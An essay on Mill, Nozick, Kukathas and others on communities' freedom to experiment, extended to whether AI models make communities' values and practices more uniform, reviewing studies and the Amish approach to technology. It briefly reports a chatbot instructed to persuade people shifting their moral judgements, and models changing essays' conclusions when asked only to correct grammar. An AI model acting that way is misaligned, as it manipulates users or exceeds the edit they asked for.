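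Mill found Mormon polygamy a harder case because the women had agreed to it. In *On Liberty* he calls it a "direct infraction" of the principle of liberty, since it bound one half of the community and freed the other half from obligations in return. He still opposed a contemporary writer who wanted a "civilisade" to stamp it out. The Mormons had moved to a remote place and did not ask other countries to recognise their marriages. Mill thought outsiders should leave them alone as long as they attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members go, and as long as the sufferers did not ask for help. He would allow outsiders to send missionaries to argue against polygamy, but not to silence its teachers.

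These are sensible conditions, but it is hard to say whether Utah met them. Mill wrote that the Mormons were the first to make the land habitable, which overlooks the Utes, Shoshone and Paiutes whom they displaced. The women also disagreed about plural marriage. In 1870 several thousand met in Salt Lake City to defend it against a bill in Congress, but a few years later Ann Eliza Young, who had left the Mormon leader Brigham Young, toured the country asking for its suppression. Mill does not say how many sufferers have to ask for help before outsiders may act.

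Mill's account of consent is weaker still. He says that a Mormon woman's marriage was as voluntary as any other woman's, and explains her choice by customs that taught women to think marriage "the one thing needful". If custom had taught women to accept almost any marriage, their acceptance tells us little about whether polygamy was good for them. Mill made a similar argument in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where he wrote that men had brought women up to be willing subjects. He could still have opposed an invasion, since weak evidence that women consented doesn't show that force would help.

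### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick based a political system on the freedom to leave. He starts with a thought experiment in which each person can create a world by imagining it, and everyone in that world can either stay or imagine another and move there. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants would rather live in any other stable world they can imagine. There would be many stable worlds because people differ so much. To illustrate this, Nozick asks the reader to picture one society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra.

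Real communities would take the place of these worlds. People could found them, join them if the members agreed, and leave when they liked. A minimal state would stop communities from attacking one another and protect the right to leave. Communities could have strict rules, so a commune could require equal shares without exception. Communities that nobody wanted to live in would lose their members, so the system would filter out bad ideas without anyone having to identify them in advance.

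Nozick lists several ways the real world differs from his model. There may be too few people who want the same kind of community, and communities affect their neighbours. Finding out about other places and moving to them takes time and money, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that these differences matter because people may stay in a community that isn't the best one for them if leaving is too expensive or dangerous. Staying shows that people prefer the place only when leaving is free and nobody is under threat.

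Suppose that life in a community is worth 50 to each of two members, and life outside would be worth 70. A young man would lose 10 by leaving, and a mother of four would lose 60, because she might lose her home and her children. He leaves and is better off by 10, but she stays until life inside is worth less than 10 to her. Her leaders can therefore treat her far worse than him before she leaves, and an observer who only counted departures would conclude that the community suited women better than men.

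Children are a harder case, since they did not choose to join. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that Nozick wanted someone to make sure children learn about the alternatives, but did not say how. The essay suggests letting adults who never received a basic education sue their parents or community leaders. This would deter some neglect, but those with the worst education would be the least likely to know that they could sue. Mill thought the state should require parents to educate every child, and should check by examination that they had.

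### Is the right to leave enough?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further than Nozick in tolerating communities that most liberals dislike. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, says Kukathas pictures a liberal society as a sea with many islands, which need not be liberal provided that people can move between them. Most liberals think freedom of association and exit are necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking they are sufficient.

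*Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?* (Kukathas, 2001) applies this to communities that treat women as inferior. Kukathas would give them no subsidies and no exemptions from the criminal law, and would let them die out if their members lost interest, but he would not let the state reform them. In his view, a practice has minimal legitimacy if members go along with it and could leave, though it is still open to criticism.

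The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin had raised three objections to this view. Leaving a group alone leaves its existing leaders in charge, and these are usually men. Women may go along with a practice because they have learned from birth to think little of themselves. And families can put great pressure on a daughter in private. Kukathas had approved of British courts annulling forced marriages when the bride appealed. Okin thought parents would learn from this that they could force a daughter to marry if they could get away with it.

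Okin argues in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that in many traditional groups, the members with most reason to leave are often the least able to, because girls get less schooling than boys and marry earlier. Many of these women would also rather be treated better where they are than lose their family and religion by leaving. People who could leave have more influence when they stay. Easier divorce, for example, seems to have changed the behaviour of some husbands whose wives never left them. So a right to leave that only men can use in practice may even increase men's power.

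Kukathas concedes that leaders will usually dominate and that families will bully some daughters into marriage. But he replies that a state strong enough to correct these imbalances will probably make them worse, because elites are also better placed to capture the state. He adds that treating women's stated preferences as the product of conditioning silences them a second time. This argument has some merit. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear a headscarf, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated, though many French feminists saw only subordination in it.

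Kukathas's main example of a state doing harm is Australia, where governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their parents and placed them with white families. Many officials meant well, yet the policy caused lasting trauma to the children and their parents, which is a strong warning against confident reformers. But Aboriginal families had no say in the policy, could not escape it and had no part in judging it, so Okin's reasons for distrusting unequal power also count against it. The example is evidence against intervening without the consent of the people the intervention is meant to help, which is a narrower conclusion than Kukathas needs.

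Slavery is a harder test for Kukathas. His theory condemns it because slaves were not free to leave, but somebody has to enforce the right to leave against people who profit from denying it. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas doubts that even a minimal state should do this, partly because its taxes could destroy communities that produce little surplus. That harm seems small compared with what slaves suffered when nobody enforced their freedom.

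In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (2010), the philosopher of education Sigal Ben-Porath looks for a policy between the two. Ben-Porath discusses the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints (FLDS), a sect that still practises polygamy. Because some men have several wives, the sect has too many young men, and some of them, known as "lost boys", leave or are sent away. Many then struggle with unemployment and drugs, which may persuade boys still in the sect to stay. Ben-Porath would keep a narrow right of exit that protects basic human rights, and add "entrance paths" into work, leisure and civic life, like those that countries offer to immigrants.

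This is probably the most useful practical proposal in the dispute, since it makes leaving easier without dismantling the community. It also suits women who do not want the police involved. *Between Intra Group Vulnerability and Inter Group Vulnerability* argues that imprisoning a woman's relatives is more likely to add to her financial and emotional distress than to relieve it. But Ben-Porath's policies are aimed at adults, so they would come too late for a girl whose parents marry her off at fifteen.

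### Five conditions

The dispute suggests five conditions for a permissible experiment: the people at risk consent, they can leave in practice, the harm is reversible, they have a say in judging the results, and few of the effects fall on outsiders. American slavery met none of these conditions, and most communities meet only some of them.

**Consent.** In 2008 Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from an FLDS ranch after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage. Ben-Porath notes that this went against the expressed wishes of some of the women. The state's supreme court soon ruled that officials had not justified removing them all, and most went home. In 2011 a jury convicted the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting two girls aged 12 and 15. An adult's agreement to a plural marriage deserves some weight even if her upbringing influenced it, but a 12-year-old's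 deserves none. Requiring consent therefore rules out the child marriages but leaves open whether to forbid polygamy among adults. Consent cannot be the only test for children, because they do not consent to any upbringing, even an ordinary one.

**Real exit.** Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and own everything in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church, and they sued for a share of its property. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them, so they left with nothing after years of work. This makes leaving very hard, but if every leaver could take a full share, a colony might have to sell its land, which would end the experiment for everyone who wanted to continue. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist Jacob Levy's remark that a culture is hardly a culture if nobody loses anything by leaving it. A modest payment, agreed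 when people join, would be a reasonable compromise. Nozick suggests something similar for members who object when a community changes its rules.

Leavers may also lose their friends and family. Swan notes that Mill allowed people to avoid someone whose way of life they disliked, and to warn others about him, but that systematic ostracism by a whole community can be terribly oppressive. The law can't make a family keep speaking to a son who has left, but it can make sure he can read and has somewhere to sleep.

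**Reversibility.** For much of the twentieth century, children in most Israeli kibbutzim (collective farming settlements) slept in communal houses instead of with their parents. A study by Abraham Sagi and colleagues (1994) found that 48 per cent of infants who slept there were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of kibbutz infants who slept at home. The groups were small, but many parents had reached a similar conclusion from experience, and by the end of the 1990s the practice had almost disappeared. The kibbutzim could repeal the rule by a vote, but children had already spent their early years under it before anyone knew the results. A rule that is easy to repeal can therefore still do permanent harm, and when children are involved, a community should base its caution on that harm.

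**A voice in judging results.** The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, used to admit the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez sued after the tribe refused her children. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court left the matter to the tribe, and in 2012 its members voted to change the rule. Kukathas could fairly point to this as reform from within, not imposed by a state. But it took more than three decades. A community that decides who its members are also decides who judges its experiments, and here the rule denied a vote to the people it harmed most, the rejected children.

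**Few spillovers.** In 2014 a measles outbreak in Ohio infected 383 people, nearly all of them Amish, after unvaccinated travellers brought the disease back from the Philippines. It hardly spread further, mainly because most other people in Ohio had been vaccinated. Whether a choice has few spillovers therefore depends on how many communities make it. It also depends on which effects count. Mill quotes a campaigner against alcohol who claimed that other people's drinking violated his "social rights". Mill replied that if disapproval counted as harm, it could justify taking away any freedom. He also accepted that some real losses, such as when a shopkeeper loses customers to a better shop, don't justify interference.

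No community will meet all five conditions perfectly, and the conditions should not count equally. A weak right of exit may be enough when the possible harm is small, but probably nothing can replace the consent of the people at risk when the harm is grave and permanent. The Australian removals show why the same conditions should apply to a state that wants to intervene.

### Should a settled question stay closed?

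An experiment has no value as information if its result could not change anyone's decision. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in every American state in 1865, and nobody now thinks a state should bring it back to collect more data. Emancipation disproved the prediction that freed people would not work, and no result of a new trial could justify owning people.

A society can forbid a practice and still allow people to argue for it. Mill thought that even the best-supported beliefs should remain open to challenge, and people can challenge a ban on slavery without enslaving anyone. Allowing such arguments reduces the danger of lock-in, in which values or institutions become very hard to revise. It also lets people find mistakes in the details of a settled question. For example, the Thirteenth Amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. Since 2018, voters in Colorado and several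 other states have removed similar exceptions from their constitutions, while California's voters declined in 2024 to ban forced labour in prisons.

It is harder to know when a question is settled. It is more likely to be settled if the people who would suffer under a practice have been able to speak, and if most of those who have lived both with it and without it reject it. Widespread agreement is not enough, since slavery was accepted for a long time. The case against slavery easily meets both conditions. Lincoln observed before the Civil War that many men wrote books to prove slavery a good thing, but none of them wanted to be a slave himself. During the war, hundreds of thousands of slaves fled to the Union army.

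Laws against homosexuality once looked just as settled. Every American state made sex between men a crime until Illinois repealed its law in 1961. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law five to four, and the majority relied on the long history of such bans. But gay people could not easily give evidence against the law, because they would have been confessing to a crime. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, told one of his clerks that he had never met a homosexual. The clerk was gay and did not say so. The Court reversed itself in 2003, after most states had repealed their laws and many people had learned that they knew someone gay.

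## Does AI reduce the variety between communities?

By 2003 the Supreme Court could look at dozens of states that had lived without laws against homosexuality. AI could make such comparisons rarer in two ways. A new option can reach every community at once, as ChatGPT did, so that no community is left without it for comparison. Communities can also take advice from the same few AI models and so stop judging independently.

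Either can happen without the other. Two hundred school systems could all buy an AI tutor in the same year and still reach their own conclusions about it. Or they could have dozens of tutors to choose from, ask the same chatbot which is best, and all buy that one.

Shared advice can improve each community's judgment while making their majority view less reliable. Suppose nine towns want to know whether a curfew would reduce violence, and each has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly on its own. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all follow an AI model that is right 80 per cent of the time, each town will be right more often, but the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time. When the model is wrong, all nine towns will make the same mistake, so none can show the others that they are wrong. A model that was right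 95 per cent of the time would improve the majority's accuracy too, although its remaining errors would be hard to discover.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend using a single algorithm for all decisions of one kind, such as hiring or lending. They doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and they conclude that no objection to it is decisive in general. That may be right for lending, where a bank can see within a few years who repaid, but a society still working out how to live has more to lose when everyone makes the same mistake.

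### How alike are the models' answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put each of 100 requests to more than 70 language models 50 times. The requests came from real conversations with chatbots and had no single right answer. To compare the answers, they used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Pairs of texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated pairs score close to 0.

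When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave identical answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that *Artificial Hivemind* compares answers to the same request only with answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as highly similar even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial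 Hivemind* did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. In their own test of 15 models, 80.5 per cent of metaphors about time mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers it is impossible to tell whether the models are less varied than people.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 390 requests in 13 languages. About three volunteers had already answered each request. The table combines their averages with medians from Schaeffer and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests.

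| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models, unrelated requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people, same request | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Models, same request but different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two different models, same request | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| One model asked twice | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Two models' answers were more alike than two people's in every language except Basque, where the smallest models often wrote nonsense. The gap between a model and people tended to be larger in languages the model translated well. If this holds as models improve, speakers of small languages will get better but more uniform answers.

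All of this concerns text, and couples who take their wedding speeches from the same chatbot could still run their marriages very differently. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, come closer to measuring values. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. Some answers favoured religion and tradition and others secular reasoning; some put security first and others self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But nearly all of the 21 models tested in English leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and the range across all 21 included only 41 per cent of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

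### Do people become more alike?

Uniform answers reduce variety between communities only if people adopt them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write short English texts on topics such as their favourite food and festival. Some, chosen at random, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals.

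With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 83.5 per cent of the time for texts written with suggestions, compared with 90.6 per cent for texts written without them. One Indian who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another who had them wrote of family gatherings, happiness and warmth. Both presumably went on celebrating Diwali as before, but the suggestions changed how an Indian described it to a stranger, which matters if other communities are to learn from the description.

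AI can also change what a text argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Those who had it write much of the essay took a neutral position 69 per cent more often than people without a chatbot. But they chose to rely on it, and people with no strong opinion may be more likely to let a chatbot write for them. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without one.

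Their second test avoids self-selection. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021 and had three companies' models revise them. The models moved all the essays in much the same direction, whereas the students' own revisions had moved them in many. The models also sometimes changed an essay's conclusion when asked only to correct the grammar. The effect seems milder in larger collections of text. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the style more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

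There is less evidence on moral opinions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral cases with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them. Their judgements shifted, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The experiment was small, and most chatbots have no such instructions. People also resist AI influence. Participants interviewed for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) did not treat an AI model as a moral authority, and when it disagreed with them they tended to think its training was incomplete, but people are often poor judges of what has influenced them.

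In the largest experiment, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans had an ordinary conversation with one of six leading models, either about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. The models, each from a different company, moved opinions in very similar ways, so using a competitor's model may not provide a second opinion. But people's opinions did not converge. On a scale from 0 to 10, their standard deviation rose by about 0.1, whereas it fell by 0.13 in earlier studies where citizens discussed the same proposals with one another. The rise was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group, so discussing the policies may not have caused it. Still, this is the best available evidence against the idea that talking to the same models soon makes everyone agree.

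Measuring variety across a whole population does not show what happens between communities, because a population can stay equally divided while its communities become alike. Suppose two towns are the same size, and 80 per cent of people in one and 20 per cent in the other want shops to close on Sundays. If support in both towns moves to 50 per cent, a survey of the whole population will show no change. But the towns may now adopt the same rule, and then neither can learn from the other how a different rule works.

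### How the loop between users and models works

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small influence could grow if it passed from one generation of models to the next. A company trains a model on what people write and on which answers they prefer. Some people who ask the model for advice adopt its views, then repeat them in their own writing and prefer answers that agree with them. When the company trains its next model on this material, the views look more popular than they were, and the new model's answers express them with more confidence. Users take this as independent support, although it partly reflects their own earlier writing and preferences.

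Qiu and colleagues put this into a mathematical model with one AI and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps making noisy measurements of it. The AI counts each user's stated opinion at a fraction λ₁ of the certainty the user claims, and each user discounts the AI's answer to a fraction λ₂ in the same way. When opinions travel from the users to the AI and back, their weight is multiplied by:

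(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Everyone ends up at the truth when this number is below 1, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer when it is above 1. With 100 users and both fractions at 0.05, it is 0.25, so old opinions fade with each round trip. With both fractions at 0.2, it is 4, so old opinions come back with four times the weight each time and swamp the new measurements.

This result assumes that users don't notice they are hearing their own opinions again, and that the AI has no evidence of its own. Real models can check some answers without relying on people's opinions, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. They have no comparable way to check whether a divorce law is fair, so the loop is more dangerous for moral questions. The assumption that trust stays fixed as the group grows is less convincing, since people may give each opinion less weight when they know it is one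 of millions.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, who took their opinions from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all of their views. On each of four topics, the agents converged near one extreme. But the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation mainly shows that the mechanism can work when opinions are expressed in words as well as in numbers.

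Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence among real users. They examined a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's models, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in the users' own messages were. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. After each of three updates to the models, the trend turned downwards. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. People may also have started using the models for different tasks, which would change their messages without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

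If the loop does operate, its effect on the variety between communities depends partly on whether they share a model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a mathematical study of writing, found that a shared assistant can draw all writers to one norm, while personalised assistants can leave each writer with a separate one. Companies have a commercial reason to personalise. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), an experiment with 1,000 people, found that participants preferred models that shared their opinions, and trusted them more.

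Personalised assistants may also slow people's adaptation to changing conditions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explores this with another mathematical model, in which each person's assistant learns their values from their past behaviour and then pulls them back towards those values. When conditions change steadily, people's values always lag a little behind the ones that would suit those conditions. If everyone in a community moves together, it follows from the equations that the assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of its pull and λ is the speed at which it updates its picture of the user. With α at 0.1, the lag triples if λ is 0.05 but grows by only a fifth if λ is 0.5. Slow assistants could therefore keep communities different by making each of them slower to respond to experience. This lasting variety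 would lack the testing and eventual agreement that make transient diversity useful.

### How AI could increase variety

AI may also make it easier for small communities to live differently. They pay more per member for anything with a fixed cost, such as accounts, legal advice or teaching materials. If these services cost $40,000 a year, a village of 50 households pays $800 per household, while a town of 5,000 households pays $8. If AI cut the cost by nine tenths, the village's disadvantage would fall from $792 to about $79 per household. A commune could then afford to keep proper accounts, and a few hundred speakers of a minority language could have textbooks in it. Fewer people might give up an unusual way of life because of the expense and paperwork.

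AI could also help communities observe each other's experiments, few of which get the publicity that Rochdale's cooperative did. A council could use a model to read and translate the records of thousands of towns and find out which had tried a rule and what happened, including the kind of failures that Mill left out of his survey of Paris workshops. Brazilian mayors adopted reminder letters after hearing about the research, which suggests that some governments would use such findings.

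Models can also be asked to disagree. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) found that AI teammates instructed to take a contrary view in group discussions led to modestly more talk of care for others than in groups without AI. More than 70 per cent of all messages contained no moral language.

The same help that makes it easier for communities to differ can also make them more alike. If forty new communes ask one model to draft their constitutions, they may all get similar voting rules and procedures for expelling members. A council that reads about other towns only in a model's summary also learns only what the summary includes. So it matters a great deal whether communities use AI to carry out decisions they have already made or to make the decisions for them. Abdulhai and colleagues found that light users' essays stayed their own, which is a small piece of evidence that people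 can keep these two uses separate.

### Can models be tuned to different values?

The easiest way to adapt a model is to tell it whom it is speaking for. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with surveys of people's values around the world. By default, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that naming a country in the prompt reduced this bias but did not remove it, and other researchers have found similar results.

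In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) instead changed the models' internal activity to try to steer their answers towards four cultures. They tested three openly available models on practical dilemmas. Steering worked much better for some models and cultures than for others. Steering a model along one dimension of values, such as tradition, also moved it along another.

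The two dimensions are also correlated in human surveys, so this may do little harm for an average country. It is a bigger problem for a community with an unusual combination of values, such as a devout group that also gives great weight to individual expression. Steering a model towards the group's piety might also steer it away from the group's individualism. Communities like this often try something new, and they are the hardest to represent with a model built from national averages.

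Zhang and colleagues had more success by changing the training data. Companies usually train a model by showing people several of its answers and recording which they prefer. If none of the answers appeals to faith, the company will never record a religious person's preference for one that does. When the researchers sampled four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. When they asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent. For values that put security first, it rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

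All the training methods they tested then became much better at teaching a model any of these values. Asking one model for varied answers also produced more useful training data than sampling 21 models in the usual way. This is encouraging, because it suggests that the models have already learned about other values and that much of the uniformity comes from their default behaviour. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale when they asked for startling or unexpected metaphors. The wording became more varied and the most common idea less dominant, though the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

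These tests show that a model can produce answers that other people, or another model, classify as traditional. They don't show that a traditional community would accept the answers as its own, or govern itself differently with such a model than with an ordinary one. Somebody also has to decide which values a community's model should have. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, propose that communities customise their own models under many separate centres of oversight, but nobody has tested this. If a village's elders control the settings, customisation protects the village from outside pressure but may give its dissenters less help than the standard model would.

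### What would show that variety is falling?

Researchers would need to measure what communities do, not only what their members write. They could count how many different rules towns try for the same problem, such as phones in schools, and how many towns keep a rule that AI models seldom recommend. An average could hide the loss of the rarest practices, which may be the most informative.

Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' answers to the World Values Survey moved apart. Their data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so the data provide a baseline for opinions but don't show ChatGPT's effects. If later surveys showed countries moving together, that would fit Hanson's worry about too little variety, but trade, migration or war could also be the cause.

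A comparison between communities that use different models would be more convincing. DellaVigna and Kim tested whether states copy their neighbours or their political allies, and researchers could add a measure of whether two governments consult the same AI model. If sharing a model predicted similar laws even among distant governments run by different parties, shared advice would be a likely cause. If instead small communities that rely on AI survived longer and kept more distinctive rules, that would support the case that AI increases variety.

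Timing would be another clue. Mill thought that when everyone changes together, as with dress, nobody is changing for a reason. If many councils reversed their position on a question within months of a new model's release, and no new results had appeared, they would probably be following the model. If they could instead name the towns whose experience had persuaded them, and those towns had really had that experience, they might have come to agree by learning from it.

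## Can communities keep choosing differently while AI changes quickly?

For more than a century, the Amish, Christians best known for travelling by horse and buggy, have been deciding which new technologies to accept. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number in North America at about 421,200, in 3,285 church districts of 20 to 40 households each. Each district sets its own rules, which differ a good deal. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, many Amish have carried mobile phones for years. Members of the strict Swartzentruber group in upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, so they ask their neighbours to make calls for them.

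### How an Amish district decides

Twice a year, before communion, the members of an Amish district review its Ordnung, the mostly unwritten rules for dress, work and technology. Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can't decide for them, but he can delay a vote on something new or ignore what people are already doing.

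Much of the learning happens between reviews. A member tries a device that the rules do not clearly cover, and the others observe its effects for months or years. They also consider what neighbouring districts think. The district may then accept the device, limit its use or ask the member to give it up.

Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s. They disconnected them all in 1910, after gossip over the lines led to a series of quarrels. Telephones were still useful at times, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. In the 1990s builders began taking mobile phones to sites that had no landline, and many districts might have accepted the phones if these had not later gained cameras and internet access. Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes one settlement's compromise, the "black-box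 phone", an ordinary handset that connects to the mobile network and runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A building crew shares it, everyone nearby can hear the call, and it can't send texts.

This comes close to an experiment in living, because the Lancaster families had lived with telephones before they gave them up. The Amish also learn from everybody else. UnHerd quotes the researcher Jameson Wetmore as saying that "the Amish use us as an experiment". The rest of society bears the risks of trying cars, television and smartphones first.

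The Amish judge a technology by whether it keeps people humble and close to their church, and they seldom question that standard. A district can learn that home telephones spread gossip, but it learns much less about whether its daughters should stay in school past fourteen. Some disputes end with people leaving. Ems (2014), in *Amish Workarounds*, recounts a conflict over kerosene refrigerators in northern Indiana in the 1980s. Many churches accepted them, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a minority moved to Michigan to live without them.

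### What makes refusal affordable

Refusing a technology is less of a hardship for the Amish than one might expect. Many of their rules forbid owning a technology but allow using it, so a carpenter who may not own a car can hire a driver, and a shopkeeper can pay a non-Amish friend to build a website. Church members help one another with medical bills and rebuild workshops that burn down. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes that American law exempts them from Social Security and from keeping children in school until sixteen. Some customers also pay more for what small farms produce. An Amish organic dairy farmer told Ohio Ag Connection that the higher price makes it "easier to stay smaller".

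Much of the Amish approach to limiting technology depends on drivers, web designers and customers who have not given that technology up, so it could not work in the same way if everyone were Amish. The Amish keep at least 85 per cent of their children in the church, but that is weak evidence of contentment because people who leave can lose their families.

Even with these advantages, competition limits what they can refuse. One Indiana business owner whom Ems interviewed found that he and his partners had under-priced their goods and lost $200,000. They installed a computerised till and stock system with the internet disabled, although they were not sure it was the right religious choice.

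In Ontario, the pressure also came from regulation. From 1977 the province required dairy farmers to ship milk from refrigerated bulk tanks instead of cans. Some Amish and Old Order Mennonite groups forbade the electricity that the tanks needed. Nurse's *Regulating the Old Orders* reports that cans carried less than 6 per cent of the province's milk by 1976, so fewer dairies could handle them. Farmers who used cans were already getting 35 cents less per hundredweight and paying 50 cents more for transport. Newspapers sympathised with the religious objectors, but the authorities granted no exemption, and farmers who would not convert gave up dairying or left the province. No law forbade their way of life, but it became much harder to maintain because nearly everyone else had changed.

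When the rest of the economy changes faster, a community has less time to decide whether to adopt a new technology. Suppose a workshop spends $85 to make a chair that sells for $100. If new machinery lowers the market price by 2 per cent a year, the workshop can do without the machinery for about eight years before it starts losing money. If the price falls by 10 per cent a year, the workshop has about a year and a half. Buyers who want a handmade chair may give the workshop longer, but few people will pay extra for milk that comes in a can.

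AI is also hard to fit into the Amish way of making rules. Ems observes that districts regulate the physical device, which works well when a device does only one or two things but is already harder with smartphones. A district could ban chatbots fairly easily, but it would have more trouble with AI inside the software that its bank or milk buyer uses. A supplier can also change what that software does between reviews.

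A government that wanted people to still be able to refuse AI could require schools, banks and public offices to offer a way to deal with them without it, much as the Lancaster families kept a telephone at the end of the lane. As with milk cans, this would cost more per person as fewer people used it.

### Is variety a means or an end?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could let whoever controls it fix their values in place for a very long time, and that nobody should be confident enough in present values to want that. He recommends a "morally exploratory world", in which societies try many ways of living and better ideas tend to win out. He suggests charter cities, which have different laws from the country around them. China used Shenzhen to test market reforms from 1980, and MacAskill also imagines Marxist, environmentalist and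 anarchist cities. He favours fairly free migration too, because where people move gives some evidence about which societies are better to live in.

This kind of exploration needs protection because if one society conquers or outgrows the others, the comparison ends without anyone learning whose values were better. MacAskill therefore accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox, in which the world may have to lock in a few institutions to prevent anyone from locking in everything else.

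Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues defend variety for a different reason in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025). They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would all agree on one ethics. They compare this axiom to the rule about parallel lines in geometry, which mathematicians can replace with another and still get a consistent theory. In their theory, disagreement is permanent, and the main question is "How can we live together?" Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they picture society as a patchwork quilt, with courts, legislatures and habits of compromise as the stitches.

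They conclude that AI systems should behave differently in different settings. A program that helps comedians may risk an offensive joke, but a company's technical helpdesk should not. Communities would shape the systems they use, which would keep adjusting to approval and complaints. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over the systems, and the company that supplied the underlying model would keep some safety limits for everyone.

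Leibo and colleagues point out that many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to build institutions that need everyone to agree, but it does not refute the axiom, because the axiom is about ideal conditions that nobody has lived in. They also accept that better information can settle some disputes, which is hard to reconcile with their view that facts depend on local norms as much as opinions do.

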